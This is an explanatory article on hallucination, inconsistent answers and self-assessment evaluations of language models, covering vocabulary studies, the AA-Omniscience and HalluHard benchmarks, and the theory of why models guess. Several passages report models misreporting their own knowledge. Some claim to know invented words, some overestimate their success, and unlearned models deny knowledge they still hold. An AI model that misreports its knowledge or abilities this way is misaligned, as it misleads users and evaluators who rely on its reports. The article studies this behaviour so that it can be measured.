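# Hallucination and inconsistent answers in language models, and what they do to evaluations based on self-assessment

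## What a self-assessment evaluation is

A self-assessment evaluation scores a language model on its claims about what it knows or can do, rather than on its performance. The tester asks the model whether it knows a subject or could finish a task, and counts the replies. These tests are quick to run, but the count does not distinguish true claims from false ones. Two faults of language models can therefore affect the results. Models hallucinate, which means that they state falsehoods as fact, and they are inconsistent, giving different answers to the same question at different times.

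### How a language model comes to answer

A language model is a program that continues text. It handles text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. From the text so far, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software around the model then picks one token at random according to those probabilities, appends it, and runs the model again on the longer text until the reply is complete. This random choice is called sampling, and a setting called temperature controls how random it is. If the model gives token $i$ a raw score $z_i$, the token's probability at temperature $T$ is proportional to $e^{z_i/T}$. At $T=1$ the software uses the model's own probabilities, and as $T$ approaches zero it picks the most probable token practically every time. If a model is asked whether it knows a word and gives "yes" a probability of 70% and "no" 30%, about three runs in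 ten will end in "no" at temperature 1. At temperature zero practically every run will end in "yes", so the tester can't tell from the answers that the model gave "no" a 30% probability.

Developers train a chat model in two main stages. They first pretrain it on a huge body of text. *Establishing Vocabulary Tests as a Benchmark for Evaluating Large Language Models* (Martínez, Conde and colleagues, 2023) describes how developers remove a token from existing text and train the model to predict it. In the second stage, chat training, developers turn this text predictor into an assistant. They train it on examples of instructions and good replies, and often also on people's ratings of its replies, which is known as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Chat training shapes the model's manner, including how readily it replies "I don't know".

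*LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues, 2025) points out that a chat-trained model may refuse questions about events after some declared date even though its developer pretrained it on later text. Such a model's account of what it knows comes from chat training and doesn't match what it learned in pretraining.

Most evaluations do not depend on that account, because they have an answer key that gives the correct answer to each question. The synonym section of the TOEFL, a test for learners of English, has 80 words with four options each, so guessing scores about 25%. Where the answers are free text, a person or a second model compares each one with a reference answer. Pęzik and colleagues wrote a key for 1,713 questions about news events, such as the date on which the actor Adan Canto died, and had another language model grade the answers from 0 to 2. They compared its grades with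 those of two people on 500 of the questions and found close agreement (Cohen's kappa was 0.81 and 0.83, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance).

### One hundred terms, asked and tested

Suppose a tester wants to find out how many of 100 technical terms a model knows. She can ask "Do you know this term?" for each one and count the yeses. Or she can write a question for each term, such as a choice among four definitions, and grade the answers. The two scores are easy to confuse because both are out of 100, but the first method, a self-assessment, counts the terms the model claims to know, while the second, a performance test, counts correct answers. A model that knew none of the terms would still get about 25 of these multiple-choice questions right by luck, but the tester knows roughly how much luck adds and can subtract it. She can't correct the self-assessment this way, because the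 yeses alone don't show how many of the claims are false.

The closest published match to the asking version is *How Many Words Does ChatGPT Know?* (Martínez, Merino-Gómez and colleagues, 2023). The team asked GPT-3.5 whether it knew the meaning of each of 91,168 Spanish words from the dictionary of the Real Academia Española, requesting a yes or no. The model answered yes for about 80%. For 100 words drawn at random, the team also asked for the meaning and checked the replies by hand, finding five wrong. For example, the model described "lavacaras", which means a flatterer, as a washbasin, apparently by combining the Spanish for "wash" and "faces". The team concluded that the yes/no count slightly overstates the model's vocabulary. That conclusion is fair for common use, though five errors in a sample of 100 are compatible with a true error rate of about 2% to 11%.

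Every word on that list was real, so a model that said yes to everything would have scored 100%. Language teachers long ago solved this problem with human learners by mixing in invented words such as "plound", which nobody can know. Most of the same team tried this on seven models, asking whether each string was an existing word. On the Spanish list, the small open model Mistral-7B said yes to all 60 real words and all 28 invented ones, so its perfect score on the real words was no evidence that it knew them. Martínez and colleagues compared it to "a boastful test taker". The same model got 68.8% on a Spanish multiple-choice test with an answer key, though that test used different words, so the two scores are only roughly comparable. GPT-4, the best of the seven, still accepted 18% of the invented Spanish words.

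A tester with 100 technical terms could add invented terms in the same way. The tester could create them as *PhantomBench* (2026) does, by recombining words and word fragments from real concepts into plausible-sounding terms, then discarding any that appear in a web-scale collection of text.

### Why testers ask at all

The most obvious reason to use self-assessment is that it takes less work. The Spanish team wanted to cover a whole dictionary, and reading 91,168 definitions would have been impractical, but a few lines of code can read yes-or-no answers. Self-assessment also needs no answer key. An expert has to write the 100 questions on technical terms, think up tempting wrong options, and check that the right option is correct, while asking "do you know this term?" requires only a list of terms.

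Testers can also ask any model questions in plain language. Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues (2026) note in *Beyond Confidence* that this includes commercial models whose developers do not expose internal probabilities, and that people without training can understand the replies.

Testers may also ask a model about situations that are impossible or very expensive to stage. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) gives the example of long interactions in which a model uses tools and deals with several parties, which are expensive to build and hard to measure faithfully. In other cases, testers could stage the attempt but want a forecast first, so they can avoid the consequences of a failure. These are the strongest reasons for asking a model to assess itself, but when a performance test is impossible, testers can't check the model's claim either.

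### What testers ask about

Researchers have asked models five kinds of questions. In most published studies, they also graded the model to find out whether its claims were true. A self-assessment evaluation uses the same questions but leaves out the grading.

In the Spanish dictionary study and the example of the 100 terms, the question is whether the model knows something. A tester can also ask how confident the model is in a particular answer. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, an early and influential study from Anthropic, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) had models propose an answer and then judge it. They defined P(True) as the probability a model assigns to a specific answer being correct, and P(IK), for "I know", as the probability that the model will answer a question correctly when its answers are sampled at temperature 1. They trained the models to predict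 P(IK) without reference to any particular answer, and compared the predictions with the share of the model's sampled answers that were right. They also cautioned that a model could learn how hard a question is in general instead of whether it, in particular, knows the answer. This doubt applies to every self-assessment question of this sort.

A third question is whether the model will succeed at a task it has not yet tried. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, asked models for their chance of success on each of 1,140 short programming tasks, and separately had them do the tasks. The researchers set the allowance for private reasoning to zero, because some models could otherwise solve the task before replying and report on a finished solution. Every model overestimated its success rate.

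After a model finishes a task, the tester can ask it whether its answer is right. Bhattacharyya and colleagues had 12 models complete 38 kinds of task and then rate themselves from 1 to 10 on confidence and six other scales, including effort and ability. Ratings of effort and ability usually separated right answers from wrong ones better than confidence ratings did. The usefulness of a self-assessment therefore depends partly on what the tester asks the model to rate.

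The remaining question is how the model tends to behave. Blandfort and Pawar asked models how often they would abandon a correct answer when a user pushed back, and compared the replies with the measured rates. Any claim a model makes about itself is a self-report, but these replies are not strictly self-assessments, because they concern behavior rather than ability. The evaluation is still built like a self-assessment evaluation and has the same weakness. Llama-3.3-70B, for example, reported a rate of 0% for every subject.

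### Training dates and forgotten material

Some testers ask a model about how it was made, often about its knowledge cutoff, the date at which its training text ends. Pęzik and colleagues asked several dozen models for this date and compared the replies with the developers' stated dates and with the results of their own graded test. The test looked for the date after which a model's answers about the news suddenly got worse. For GPT-4o, all three pointed to October 2023, but other models gave dates that were far off.

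| Model | Model's own claim | Developer's stated date | Drop in the graded test |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (August 2024 version) | October 2023 | October 2023 | October 2023 |
| Grok-4 | late 2023 | November 2024 | November 2024 to January 2025 |
| gpt-oss-120b | September 2021 | July 2024 | September 2023 |

The developer's date is also an imperfect standard. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) warns that the date may cover only pretraining, while data collected later for chat training contains small amounts of newer information.

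Financial analysts sometimes test a model's forecasts on past events. This test, called a backtest, is meaningful only if the model does not already know the outcomes, and one safeguard is to ask the model whether it knows them. Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Don't Know What They Know*, tested that safeguard on 2,226 dated facts about US prices, interest rates and economic statistics. They offered each possible value twice, once with the words "I know this value" and once with "I do not know this value", so that a single choice gave both an answer and a claim. They also asked for the value alone in a separate question. The accuracy score excluded numerical facts that a model could get right by repeating the previous month's figure. On the remaining facts, where chance is about 27%, GPT-5 picked the correct value 76% of the time, but it claimed to know only 38% of the full set.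 Of the scored facts that it said it did not know, it got 61% right.

An analyst who kept only the facts that GPT-5 labeled unknown would therefore fill the backtest with outcomes the model could reproduce. GPT-5's answers understated its knowledge, while Mistral's overstated its knowledge of the Spanish words, so no general rule, such as reducing the count of yes answers by a tenth, could correct both.

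Claims of ignorance also matter in unlearning, the attempt to make a trained model forget something, such as knowledge useful for making biological weapons. One measure of success is the rejection rate, the share of questions on the subject it was meant to forget that the model declines or answers with a statement of uncertainty. *Unlearners Can Lie* (Gu, Du and colleagues, 2026) shows how this rate can mislead. Models that one unlearning method had trained to say "I don't know" declined often but still did well on multiple-choice questions about the same subject, so they had learned to deny the knowledge while much of it remained.

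Gu and colleagues found a different failure when they added "I don't know" as an option to multiple-choice questions. Models trained with some other unlearning methods chose it very often. The researchers then kept the option in place but changed its wording to an irrelevant sentence, "I like the weather in California". A model that had chosen the option for its meaning should stop choosing it after this change, so similar rates for the two wordings point to a habit of picking that position in the list. When the researchers shuffled the options, the high rates fell toward chance.

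### Reliability and validity

Psychologists judge a measure by its reliability, which is whether it gives consistent results when repeated, and its validity, which is whether it measures what it is meant to measure. A bathroom scale that reads three kilograms too high every morning is reliable but not valid. In the example of the 100 terms, the tester can check reliability by asking again, on another day or in slightly different words, and comparing the two lists of yeses. To check validity, she needs evidence beyond the model's claims, such as its answers to a graded question on each term.

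The Spanish dictionary study included a small test of reliability. Martínez and colleagues asked the model whether each word was "correct" in Spanish and, separately, whether it was "valid", expecting the same answer. The model said yes at slightly different rates, and it called a few words correct but not valid. Changing the question made a larger difference. The model said yes for about 80% of words when asked "do you know the meaning", but for between 40% and 50% with the other wordings, although every word came from the dictionary.

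A model's answers about itself can be consistent without being accurate, so a tester who checks only for consistency could trust wrong answers. Blandfort and Pawar split models' predictions of their own behaviour into halves and found that the halves agreed. Yet across nine behavioural evaluations, the average correlation between the predictions and what the models did was only 0.04, where 1 would be a perfect match in pattern and 0 is none.

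A simple comparison with a graded test also doesn't settle validity. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) cautions that response bias, a general tendency to give one reply, can affect plain agreement between accuracy and self-report. For example, if a model can answer 90 of the 100 terms and says yes to all of them, its claims match its performance on 90 terms, but it has not identified any of the ten it does not know.

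An early attempt to examine both properties together was a benchmark, a published set of test questions with rules for scoring, by Chern, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *BEHONEST*. They ran nine models through ten scenarios, which covered knowledge of the model's own limits, deception, and consistency. For the first they needed to establish what a model knows without taking its word for it. They drew several answers to each question at a temperature above zero and counted the question as known if the model could get it right in this way. Then they took one answer with the randomness switched off and computed

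$$\text{self-knowledge rate} = \frac{N_{\text{correct and known}} + N_{\text{"I don't know" and unknown}}}{N},$$

where $N$ is the number of questions. The definition of "known" is an approximation, as the team acknowledged. A model may hold a fact that it produces only under some other wording, and a lucky run of samples can make a guess look like knowledge.

To test consistency, Chern and colleagues changed the spacing and capitalization of a prompt and measured how much accuracy changed. They also asked the model whether its earlier answer was reasonable, and tested whether it would keep its first choice when told, "Are you sure? I think the answer is", followed by a wrong option. They gave each model separate overall scores for self-knowledge and consistency, so that high consistency could not offset false claims to knowledge. The 2024 models could generally state what they knew, but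 they seldom declined of their own accord when they did not know.

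## What hallucination is and how it is measured

A language model hallucinates when it presents a plausible statement as fact, but the statement is false or has no support in the text the user supplied or in the world. The word comes from psychology, where it means perceiving something that is not there. *Large Language Models Hallucination* (Alansari and Luqman, 2025) defines it for language models as text that is fluent and grammatical but inaccurate or without outside evidence. The fluency makes the errors hard to notice. The much simpler language models of earlier decades also produced false text, but it was often obvious nonsense.

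Researchers disagree about whether a hallucination is a false statement or an unsupported one. The definition determines which answers count toward a published hallucination rate.

### The taxonomies

A 2023 survey of text generation by Ji and colleagues divides hallucinations into intrinsic ones, which contradict the source text, and extrinsic ones, which add something the source can neither confirm nor refute. This division suits tasks such as summarizing, where the model works from a source. Alansari and Luqman illustrate both types with a question about who wrote *Pride and Prejudice*. If the source names Jane Austen and the model answers "Charles Dickens", the hallucination is intrinsic. If the model correctly names Austen but adds that she completed the manuscript in 1797, a date the source does not mention, the hallucination is extrinsic, even if the date is right.

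In 2023, Zhang and colleagues sorted hallucinations by what the output conflicts with: the user's input, the model's own earlier text, or established fact. A model's output conflicts with the input if it lists almonds in a recipe after the user asked for one without nuts. It conflicts with the model's earlier text if it calls a footballer a goalkeeper and two paragraphs later a striker, and with fact if it names Jeddah as the capital of Saudi Arabia.

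Huang and colleagues divided hallucinations into two types, factuality and faithfulness. A factuality hallucination contradicts a known fact, as with Jeddah, or fabricates something that nobody can verify, such as a 2022 trip to Mars by someone named Sarah Collins. A faithfulness hallucination departs from the user's instructions, the supplied text, or sound logic. Alansari and Luqman give an example of each: a model that replies in English to a request for an Arabic translation, one that discusses city recycling when the passage was about marine life, and one that calculates 5 + 5 × 5 as 50.

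The surveys of 2025 and 2026 mostly add to the study of causes and remedies. Alansari and Luqman keep the types above, trace causes through six stages of a model's development, and sort detection methods into five families, none of which always works well. For instance, methods that rely on the model's own uncertainty often miss false answers that the model gives with high confidence. Lamba, Tiwari and Gaur (2026), in *Hallucinations in LLMs*, organize the subject by the stage at which a hallucination arises (data, training or use) and by whether a study explains, detects, mitigates or prevents it. With benchmarks added, their scheme has 13 aspects, and they found that none of ten earlier surveys covered more than six. However, they devised the 13 aspects themselves, and they analyze only 30 of the 157 articles their search found. They dropped 58 because they could not get the full text.

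### Error, lying, confabulation and luck

The calculation that gives 50 is a hallucination in Huang's scheme, but it would not be one in *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of long answers with citations. *HalluHard* defines a hallucination as an ungrounded output, meaning one that neither the documents in the conversation nor the knowledge in the model's parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) support. It excludes faulty reasoning, out-of-date training data, and searches that fetch the wrong document, because these involve different abilities.

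Out-of-date training data makes it hard in practice to tell hallucination from ordinary error. Suppose a model's training text ends in 2024 and a user asks who heads a certain ministry. The model names a politician who left the post in 2025. The answer is false but well supported by the training text, so by Fan's definition it is an error and not a hallucination. A grader with an answer key would mark it wrong. Published hallucination rates usually include some such errors, since most graders see only the answer and not its cause.

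To lie is to say something one believes is false in order to mislead, so a false statement alone is not enough to show that its source lied. One hard case comes from the unlearning experiments by Gu and colleagues, in which models denied having knowledge they still had. The paper's title says that such models "can lie", and the denials were false. But the models had learned that reply in training, and retaining the knowledge is not evidence that they aimed to mislead. Without such evidence, it is safer to call the reply a false self-report.

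Confabulation is a term from neurology for filling gaps in a damaged memory with invented recollections that the patient sincerely believes. Some writers prefer this word for language models because it suggests filling gaps rather than seeing things. Lamba and colleagues use the parallel only as an explanatory analogy and do not claim the two processes are equivalent. Confabulation is also narrower than hallucination. A model that misreports a document it has been given has hallucinated, but it had no gap in memory to fill. The boundary is harder to place when a model states a medical recommendation correctly but attributes it to a guideline that does not exist. A grader who checked only the recommendation would mark the answer right, while Fan and colleagues would count the claim as a hallucination because the reference is false.

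A model can produce a true statement by a lucky guess. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), another benchmark, includes a question about which Arkansas county contained the farm at issue in a 1963 court case. The answer is Faulkner County, one of 75 in the state, so a model that picked a county at random would be marked correct about once in 75 tries. The guess would still be a hallucination under the groundedness definition. Testers can make lucky guesses rarer by asking for exact names, dates and numbers, but they cannot tell whether any single correct answer was a guess.

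### Where a false "I know this" belongs

Suppose a model tells the tester from the earlier example that it knows a technical term, but then cannot pick out the definition. The division into intrinsic and extrinsic hallucination does not help, because there is no source text to compare with the claim. In Zhang's scheme, the claim conflicts with a fact, though the fact is about the model. It also conflicts with the model's own text if the tester asks for the definition in the same conversation and the model answers that it does not know. In Huang's scheme, the claim is a factuality hallucination. None of these taxonomies has a category for a model's claims about itself, and Alansari and Luqman's examples of the types all concern the outside world, a supplied text or a calculation.

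Fan's definition seems to fit better because it mentions the knowledge in the model's parameters. "I know this term" is true only if that knowledge is there, so a false claim to know is ungrounded almost by definition. Graders normally check a statement against an answer key or documents they find on the web, but no document records which terms a particular model knows, so they have to test the model itself. A false "I know this" is therefore a hallucination under most of the definitions, but the usual methods of detecting hallucinations would not catch it.

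A model can also falsely claim not to know something. In the study by Qian and colleagues, GPT-5 denied knowing economic figures that it could pick out. Hallucination benchmarks count "I don't know" as abstention (declining to answer) and do not check whether it is true.

### What to divide by

A grader who allows abstention sorts replies into right, wrong and declined, and sometimes adds a grade for partly right answers. Accuracy is the share of all questions that the model gets right. The hallucination rate has no standard definition. The numerator is always the number of wrong answers, but some testers divide by all the questions, some by the questions the model attempted, and some by the questions it did not answer correctly. The choice of denominator can reverse the ranking of two models. Suppose two models each face the same 100 questions.

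| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 80 | 40 |
| Wrong | 15 | 24 |
| Declined | 5 | 36 |
| Wrong, as a share of all questions | 15% | 24% |
| Wrong, as a share of questions attempted | 16% | 38% |
| Wrong, as a share of questions not answered correctly | 75% | 40% |

Model A is the better choice for someone who wants few false answers. But when it lacks the right answer, it makes up an answer three times out of four, while Model B declines more often. The last row matters most for self-assessment because it reflects whether a model recognizes what it doesn't know. It is close to a false-claim rate, the share of unknown items that a model claims to know or acts as if it knows.

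This measure has a weakness too, because it can rise even when a model gives no more false answers. Suppose Model B's developer teaches it the answers to 30 questions it used to decline. It now gets 70 right, gets the same 24 wrong, and declines 6. Its rate doubles from 40% to 80%, because only 30 questions remain in the denominator. Such a rate is hard to interpret without the model's accuracy.

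### Short questions: SimpleQA and AA-Omniscience

OpenAI's SimpleQA, published in 2024, was an influential early test of this type. It consists of short factual questions, each with a single indisputable answer that should not change over time. Graders mark each reply as correct, incorrect or not attempted. Models that can search the web have little room left to improve on the test. Fan and colleagues cite an accuracy of 95.1% for GPT-5-thinking with search, and OpenAI puts the error rate of the questions at about 3%.

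Jackson and colleagues at the testing company Artificial Analysis built AA-Omniscience to be harder and to penalize guessing. A program running on GPT-5 wrote 6,000 questions from authoritative sources, covering 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering. It also reworded or discarded ambiguous questions. For example, it turned a question about which case addressed "remoteness of damage" in contract law into one about a Privy Council case from 2020. The models answer from memory, without tools. They are told to give only the answer, and to say so if they do not know it, because that is better than a wrong answer.

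Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, assigns one of four grades. One question asks for the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place, in million Btu per short ton. The reply "24.8" is correct, "25" is partially correct, "28.0" is incorrect, and a reply that the model is not certain counts as not attempted. If $c$, $p$, $i$ and $a$ are the numbers of correct, partially correct, incorrect and unattempted questions, then

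$$\text{hallucination rate} = \frac{i}{p+i+a}, \qquad \text{net score} = 100\cdot\frac{c-i}{c+p+i+a}.$$

The hallucination rate uses the denominator in the last row of the table above. The net score subtracts a point for each wrong answer but nothing for declining. When the benchmark appeared in November 2025, only three of 36 models scored above zero, so a program that declined every question would have scored zero and ranked fourth. GPT-5 and Grok 4 had the highest accuracy, 39%, with hallucination rates of 81% and 64%. Claude 4.5 Haiku answered only 16% of the questions correctly but had a lower hallucination rate, 26%. Larger models generally answered more questions correctly, but they did not consistently hallucinate less.

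Two details of the grading affect what the hallucination rate means. One question asks for the version of a software library in the form x.y.z. The correct answer is "1.5.0", and the grading instructions count "1.5" as incorrect, so the reply adds to the hallucination rate even though it is incomplete rather than invented. Another question asks who first proposed a thought experiment about fake barns. The model replies that it doesn't know, but that it could have been Alvin Goldman or Carl Ginet. The correct answer is Ginet, but the grader must mark the question as not attempted because of the disclaimer. A model that understates its knowledge can therefore appear honest about what it knows.

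In October 2026 Artificial Analysis (2026) released version 1.1 of its question set. It removed questions that were public or had become too easy, corrected faulty ones and added new ones. The current set has 3,000 private questions, which each model answers once, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*. Most models score lower on it than on the old set, so rates from 2025 and late 2026 are not directly comparable.

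The next table draws on two Artificial Analysis sources: the leaderboard, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, and a launch article from 28 October, *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). Figures marked "about" are calculated from the published ones, which are rounded.

| Model | Right | Wrong, of all questions | Hallucination rate (wrong, of those not right) | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48% | about 2% | 4% | 46 |
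| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58% | about 4% to 5% | 11% | 54 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | about 65% | about 17% | 50% | 48 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | about 22% | about 70% | 46 |

Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Fable 5.1 have the same net score. Argon gives a wrong answer to about one question in fifty and leaves about half unanswered or only partly answered. Fable 5.1 gives far more correct answers, but also about ten times as many wrong ones. OpenAI's newest models are closer to Fable 5.1. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (17 November 2026) reports hallucination rates of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol, although Astra's accuracy was second only to Claude Fable 5.2's. Both models were told that admitting ignorance is better than a wrong answer, but when they lack the right answer they still give a wrong one more than half the time.

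A model doesn't need much knowledge to get a low hallucination rate, because it can decline to answer nearly every question. In June 2026, before the questions changed, the lowest rate that Artificial Analysis listed was 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model.

### The 4.2% figure for Gemini 4 Carbon

In November, the news article *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* (Voss, 2026) reported a much lower number for Carbon, attributing it to a 7 November update of AA-Omniscience v1.1. This does not match the benchmark's own figures from the preceding days. The launch article and the 1 November leaderboard both give 11% for Carbon and 4% for Argon, Google's previous model. *Google unveils Gemini 4 Carbon, retaking the world's no. 1 spot* (Franzen, 2026) also reported at the launch that Carbon hallucinated more than Argon.

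The article most likely gave Argon's rate as Carbon's. Voss describes the figure as the lowest among models that answer at least 45% of questions correctly, which fits Argon, whose accuracy is 48%. The figure could also be Carbon's wrong answers as a share of all questions, which is between 4% and 5%. Artificial Analysis may instead have revised the result on 7 November, but a drop from 11% to 4.2% in about a week would be surprising for an unchanged model on a benchmark whose scores barely move between runs. Until the company publishes such a revision, 11% is the better figure.

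### Long answers: HalluHard

Fan and colleagues designed HalluHard to measure hallucination in three-turn conversations about specialized subjects. They prepared 950 opening questions, 250 each on legal cases, research papers and medical guidelines, and 200 on programming. Another model plays the user and asks two follow-up questions, one after each of the first two answers. Every request includes an instruction to support factual claims with citations.

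In the three subjects other than programming, a judging program extracts individual claims from each answer and checks a sample of up to five. It looks for the cited source, reads the full text where it can, including PDFs, and counts the claim as a hallucination if the source doesn't exist or doesn't support it. In one example, a model cites the SimpleQA paper correctly but says its questions cover time-sensitive knowledge, when the paper requires answers that do not change. The hallucination rate is the share of checked claims that fail. For programming, the judge looks for invented packages, imports and functions, and counts the whole answer as a hallucination if it finds any.

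To check the judge's reliability, two postgraduate students labeled more than 120 claims by hand. The judge agreed with their joint verdict in 97.0% of cases on whether the reference was right, and in 87.9% on whether the source supported the claim. The students agreed with each other on whether the source supported the claim 92.5% of the time. The judge's verdicts on content are therefore somewhat noisy, but the noise is small compared with the measured rates.

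Without web search, every model the team tested hallucinated on more than half of the material on average. GPT-5.2-thinking had the lowest rate, at 53.8%, compared with 61.9% for Gemini 3 Pro and 85.1% for the small GPT-5-nano. With search, GPT-5.2-thinking's rate fell to 38.2%. Claude Opus 4.5's average rate halved, though the reduction varied by subject.

| Claude Opus 4.5 | Legal cases | Research | Medical guidelines | Programming | Average |
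|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without web search | 44.8% | 84.0% | 85.6% | 25.7% | 60.0% |
| With web search | 33.0% | 29.6% | 29.2% | 29.0% | 30.2% |

Search reduced invented references much more than unsupported content. On the research questions, it cut Opus 4.5's bad references from 38.6% of claims to 7.0%, but in 29.5% of claims the cited source still did not support what the model said. Depending on the model, between 3% and 20% of the wrong references from the first turn reappeared later in the conversation.

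These results date from February 2026, and the models tested are now at least one generation old. The results don't show how Gemini 4, GPT-6 or Claude Opus 5.5 would do on HalluHard.

### Why one benchmark gives 4% and another 60%

Part of the gap comes from comparing different models. Argon's 4% is unusually low for AA-Omniscience, where Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra both have rates of 50%. Comparing Argon's rate with the 60% for Claude Opus 4.5 on HalluHard mixes a difference between benchmarks with a difference between models.

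AA-Omniscience counts questions, while HalluHard counts claims. Each question a model declines lowers its hallucination rate on AA-Omniscience, but a sentence admitting ignorance does not change its rate on HalluHard. HalluHard's judge also fails a true claim if the model cites the wrong source for it, while AA-Omniscience does not require sources.

The instructions probably matter at least as much. A model taking AA-Omniscience is told that it is better to admit ignorance than to be wrong. A model taking HalluHard is told to give citations, and in most of the tests it has to recall them from memory, including what a particular paper says. Fan and colleagues saw the effect of format when models declined far more often on a separate set of 350 short questions than they had in long answers. A low hallucination rate on short questions is therefore a poor guide to how often the same model will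 invent details in a long reply.

Other test designs give different rates. *HalluWorld* (2026) compares a model's statements with a small artificial world whose true state the testers know. On the hardest settings of its grid world, o3, an OpenAI model from 2025, had an average hallucination rate of 15.5%, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 20.0%. The rate for o3 ranged from 0% in some of these settings to 31% in another. A measured rate therefore applies only to a particular kind of question, set of instructions and way of counting, and not to the model in general.

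### Invented items and obscure ones

The 350 short questions are also relevant to the use of invented terms to catch false claims of knowledge. Fan and colleagues used the same wording to ask about artworks and research papers that did not exist and about real but obscure ones, such as works by little-known artists in local galleries and papers with fewer than 50 citations. Models tended to decline when the item was fictitious and to give false answers when it was real but obscure. The team suggests that an invented title has no consistent trace in the training text, while an obscure real one has just enough of a trace to prompt a guess.

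If that pattern also holds when testers ask "Do you know this term?", testing with invented terms will underestimate how often a model falsely claims knowledge. The model might reject every invented term and still falsely claim to know many rare but real ones.

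## Why models state falsehoods with confidence

A model that declined every question it could not answer correctly would have a hallucination rate of zero on AA-Omniscience. Most models guess instead. The best-developed explanation comes from *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), by Kalai, Nachum and colleagues at OpenAI and the Georgia Institute of Technology. They argued that pretraining leads a model to produce some falsehoods even if its training text contains none, and that the usual way of scoring models then rewards guessing. They published a revised version in *Nature* as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026). The argument about pretraining rests on theorems, while the one about scoring combines a short proof with a harder-to-establish claim about how developers choose models.

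### Judging statements and making them

Kalai and colleagues prove that a pretrained model that does badly at judging whether a statement is valid must also do badly at producing valid statements.

The analysis starts with a finite set of plausible texts and divides it into valid texts, $V$, and errors, $E$. It counts "I don't know" as valid. It also assumes that the training text contains no errors, which favors the model. The model gives each text a probability, and its error rate, $\text{err}$, is the total probability it gives to texts in $E$.

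The next step turns the model into a judge. Half the items in the judge's test are valid texts, which appear as often as they do in the training distribution. The other half are errors picked uniformly at random. The judge accepts a text if the model gives it a probability above $1/|E|$, where $|E|$ is the number of possible errors, and otherwise rejects it. If $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ (for "is it valid") is the share of items it misjudges, then for any model

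$$\text{err} \;\geq\; 2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta.$$

Here $\delta$ is the difference between the total probability the model gives to the accepted texts and their total share of the training distribution.

The proof covers the judge's two kinds of mistake. The judge accepts a false statement only if the model gives it a probability above $1/|E|$, so each false statement it accepts adds at least that much to the model's error rate. The same statement makes up only $1/(2|E|)$ of the judge's test, which gives the factor of two.

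The judge can also reject valid statements that occur in the training text. The total probability that the model gives to rejected texts differs from the training distribution's by at most $\delta$. The model gives each rejected valid text a probability of at most $1/|E|$, so together these texts account for at most $|V|/|E|$. The rest of the model's probability on rejected texts falls on errors.

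The bound can be tight, as a small example shows. Suppose a model must give the birthday of someone who never appears in its training text, and it can reply only with a date. One date is valid and 364 are false. With no information favoring any date, the model gives each a probability of 1/365, just below the threshold of 1/364, so the judge rejects them all. It classifies the false dates correctly and the true one incorrectly. The true date makes up half the test, so $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ is one half. The judge accepts nothing, so $\delta$ is zero. The theorem gives an error rate of at least 1 − 1/364, and the actual rate is 364/365, both about 99.7%.

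Now suppose the model can also reply "I don't know" and always does, although the training distribution would give the date. It makes no errors. This is consistent with the theorem because $\delta$ rises to 1 when the model puts all its probability on a reply that the training distribution never gives to this question. Abstaining therefore avoids errors, but the model's replies no longer match the text it learned to imitate.

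Pretraining discourages that departure. Kalai and colleagues consider multiplying the probability of every accepted text by a factor $s$, then rescaling so that the total is still one. They show that $\delta$ equals the steepness of the training loss (the measure of prediction error that pretraining reduces) at $s = 1$. If $\delta$ were not zero, a small change in $s$ would lower the loss, so a well-trained model should have a small $\delta$. A small $\delta$ is a weak form of calibration because it constrains the model's probabilities at only one threshold.

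### Facts that appear once

The bound matters only where the judge does badly. Spelling follows patterns that a model can learn, so a pretrained model seldom misspells. *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), OpenAI's plain-language summary of the paper, uses pet photographs as an analogy. A program can learn to tell cats from dogs with enough labeled examples, but it can't learn to predict a pet's birthday from a photo, however many examples it sees.

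People's birthdays are equally arbitrary. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, and told it to respond only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates.

For arbitrary facts they prove a more specific result. It assumes that the answer to each question is random and unrelated to the other answers, that there is only one way to write it, and that each training example gives either the right answer or an abstention. The singleton rate, $\text{sr}$, is the number of questions that the training text answers exactly once, divided by the number of training examples, $N$. With a probability of at least 99%,

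$$\text{err} \;\geq\; \text{sr} - \frac{2}{\min_c |E_c|} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta,$$

where $|E_c|$ is the number of wrong answers to question $c$. If 20% of the birthday statements in the training text concern people whose birthday appears there only once, a pretrained model should give wrong answers to at least about 20% of birthday questions. The questions have to come up as often as they do in the training text, so famous people count for more than obscure ones.

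The theorem holds even for a model that remembers every training example perfectly, so it does not depend on models forgetting what they have seen only once. Counting the facts that appear once gives an estimate of how many are missing altogether, using a method that Alan Turing devised. If a fifth of the birthday statements so far were about people who came up only once, about a fifth of new statements will probably be about people who have not come up at all.

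The proof, in the supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, relies on the fact that training cannot depend on answers missing from the data. Those answers could just as well be chosen at random after training, so no model can predict them better than chance. The supplement also describes a model that comes close to the limit. It memorizes every answer it has seen. On other questions, it abstains as often as the training distribution does and otherwise guesses at random.

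The correction terms can be large for small data sets. For birthdays, the first is 2/364, or about half a percentage point. With a million training examples, the second is almost 12 points, so a singleton rate of 20% guarantees only that the error rate is at least about 8%, even if $\delta$ is zero. With 100 million examples, that minimum rises to about 18%.

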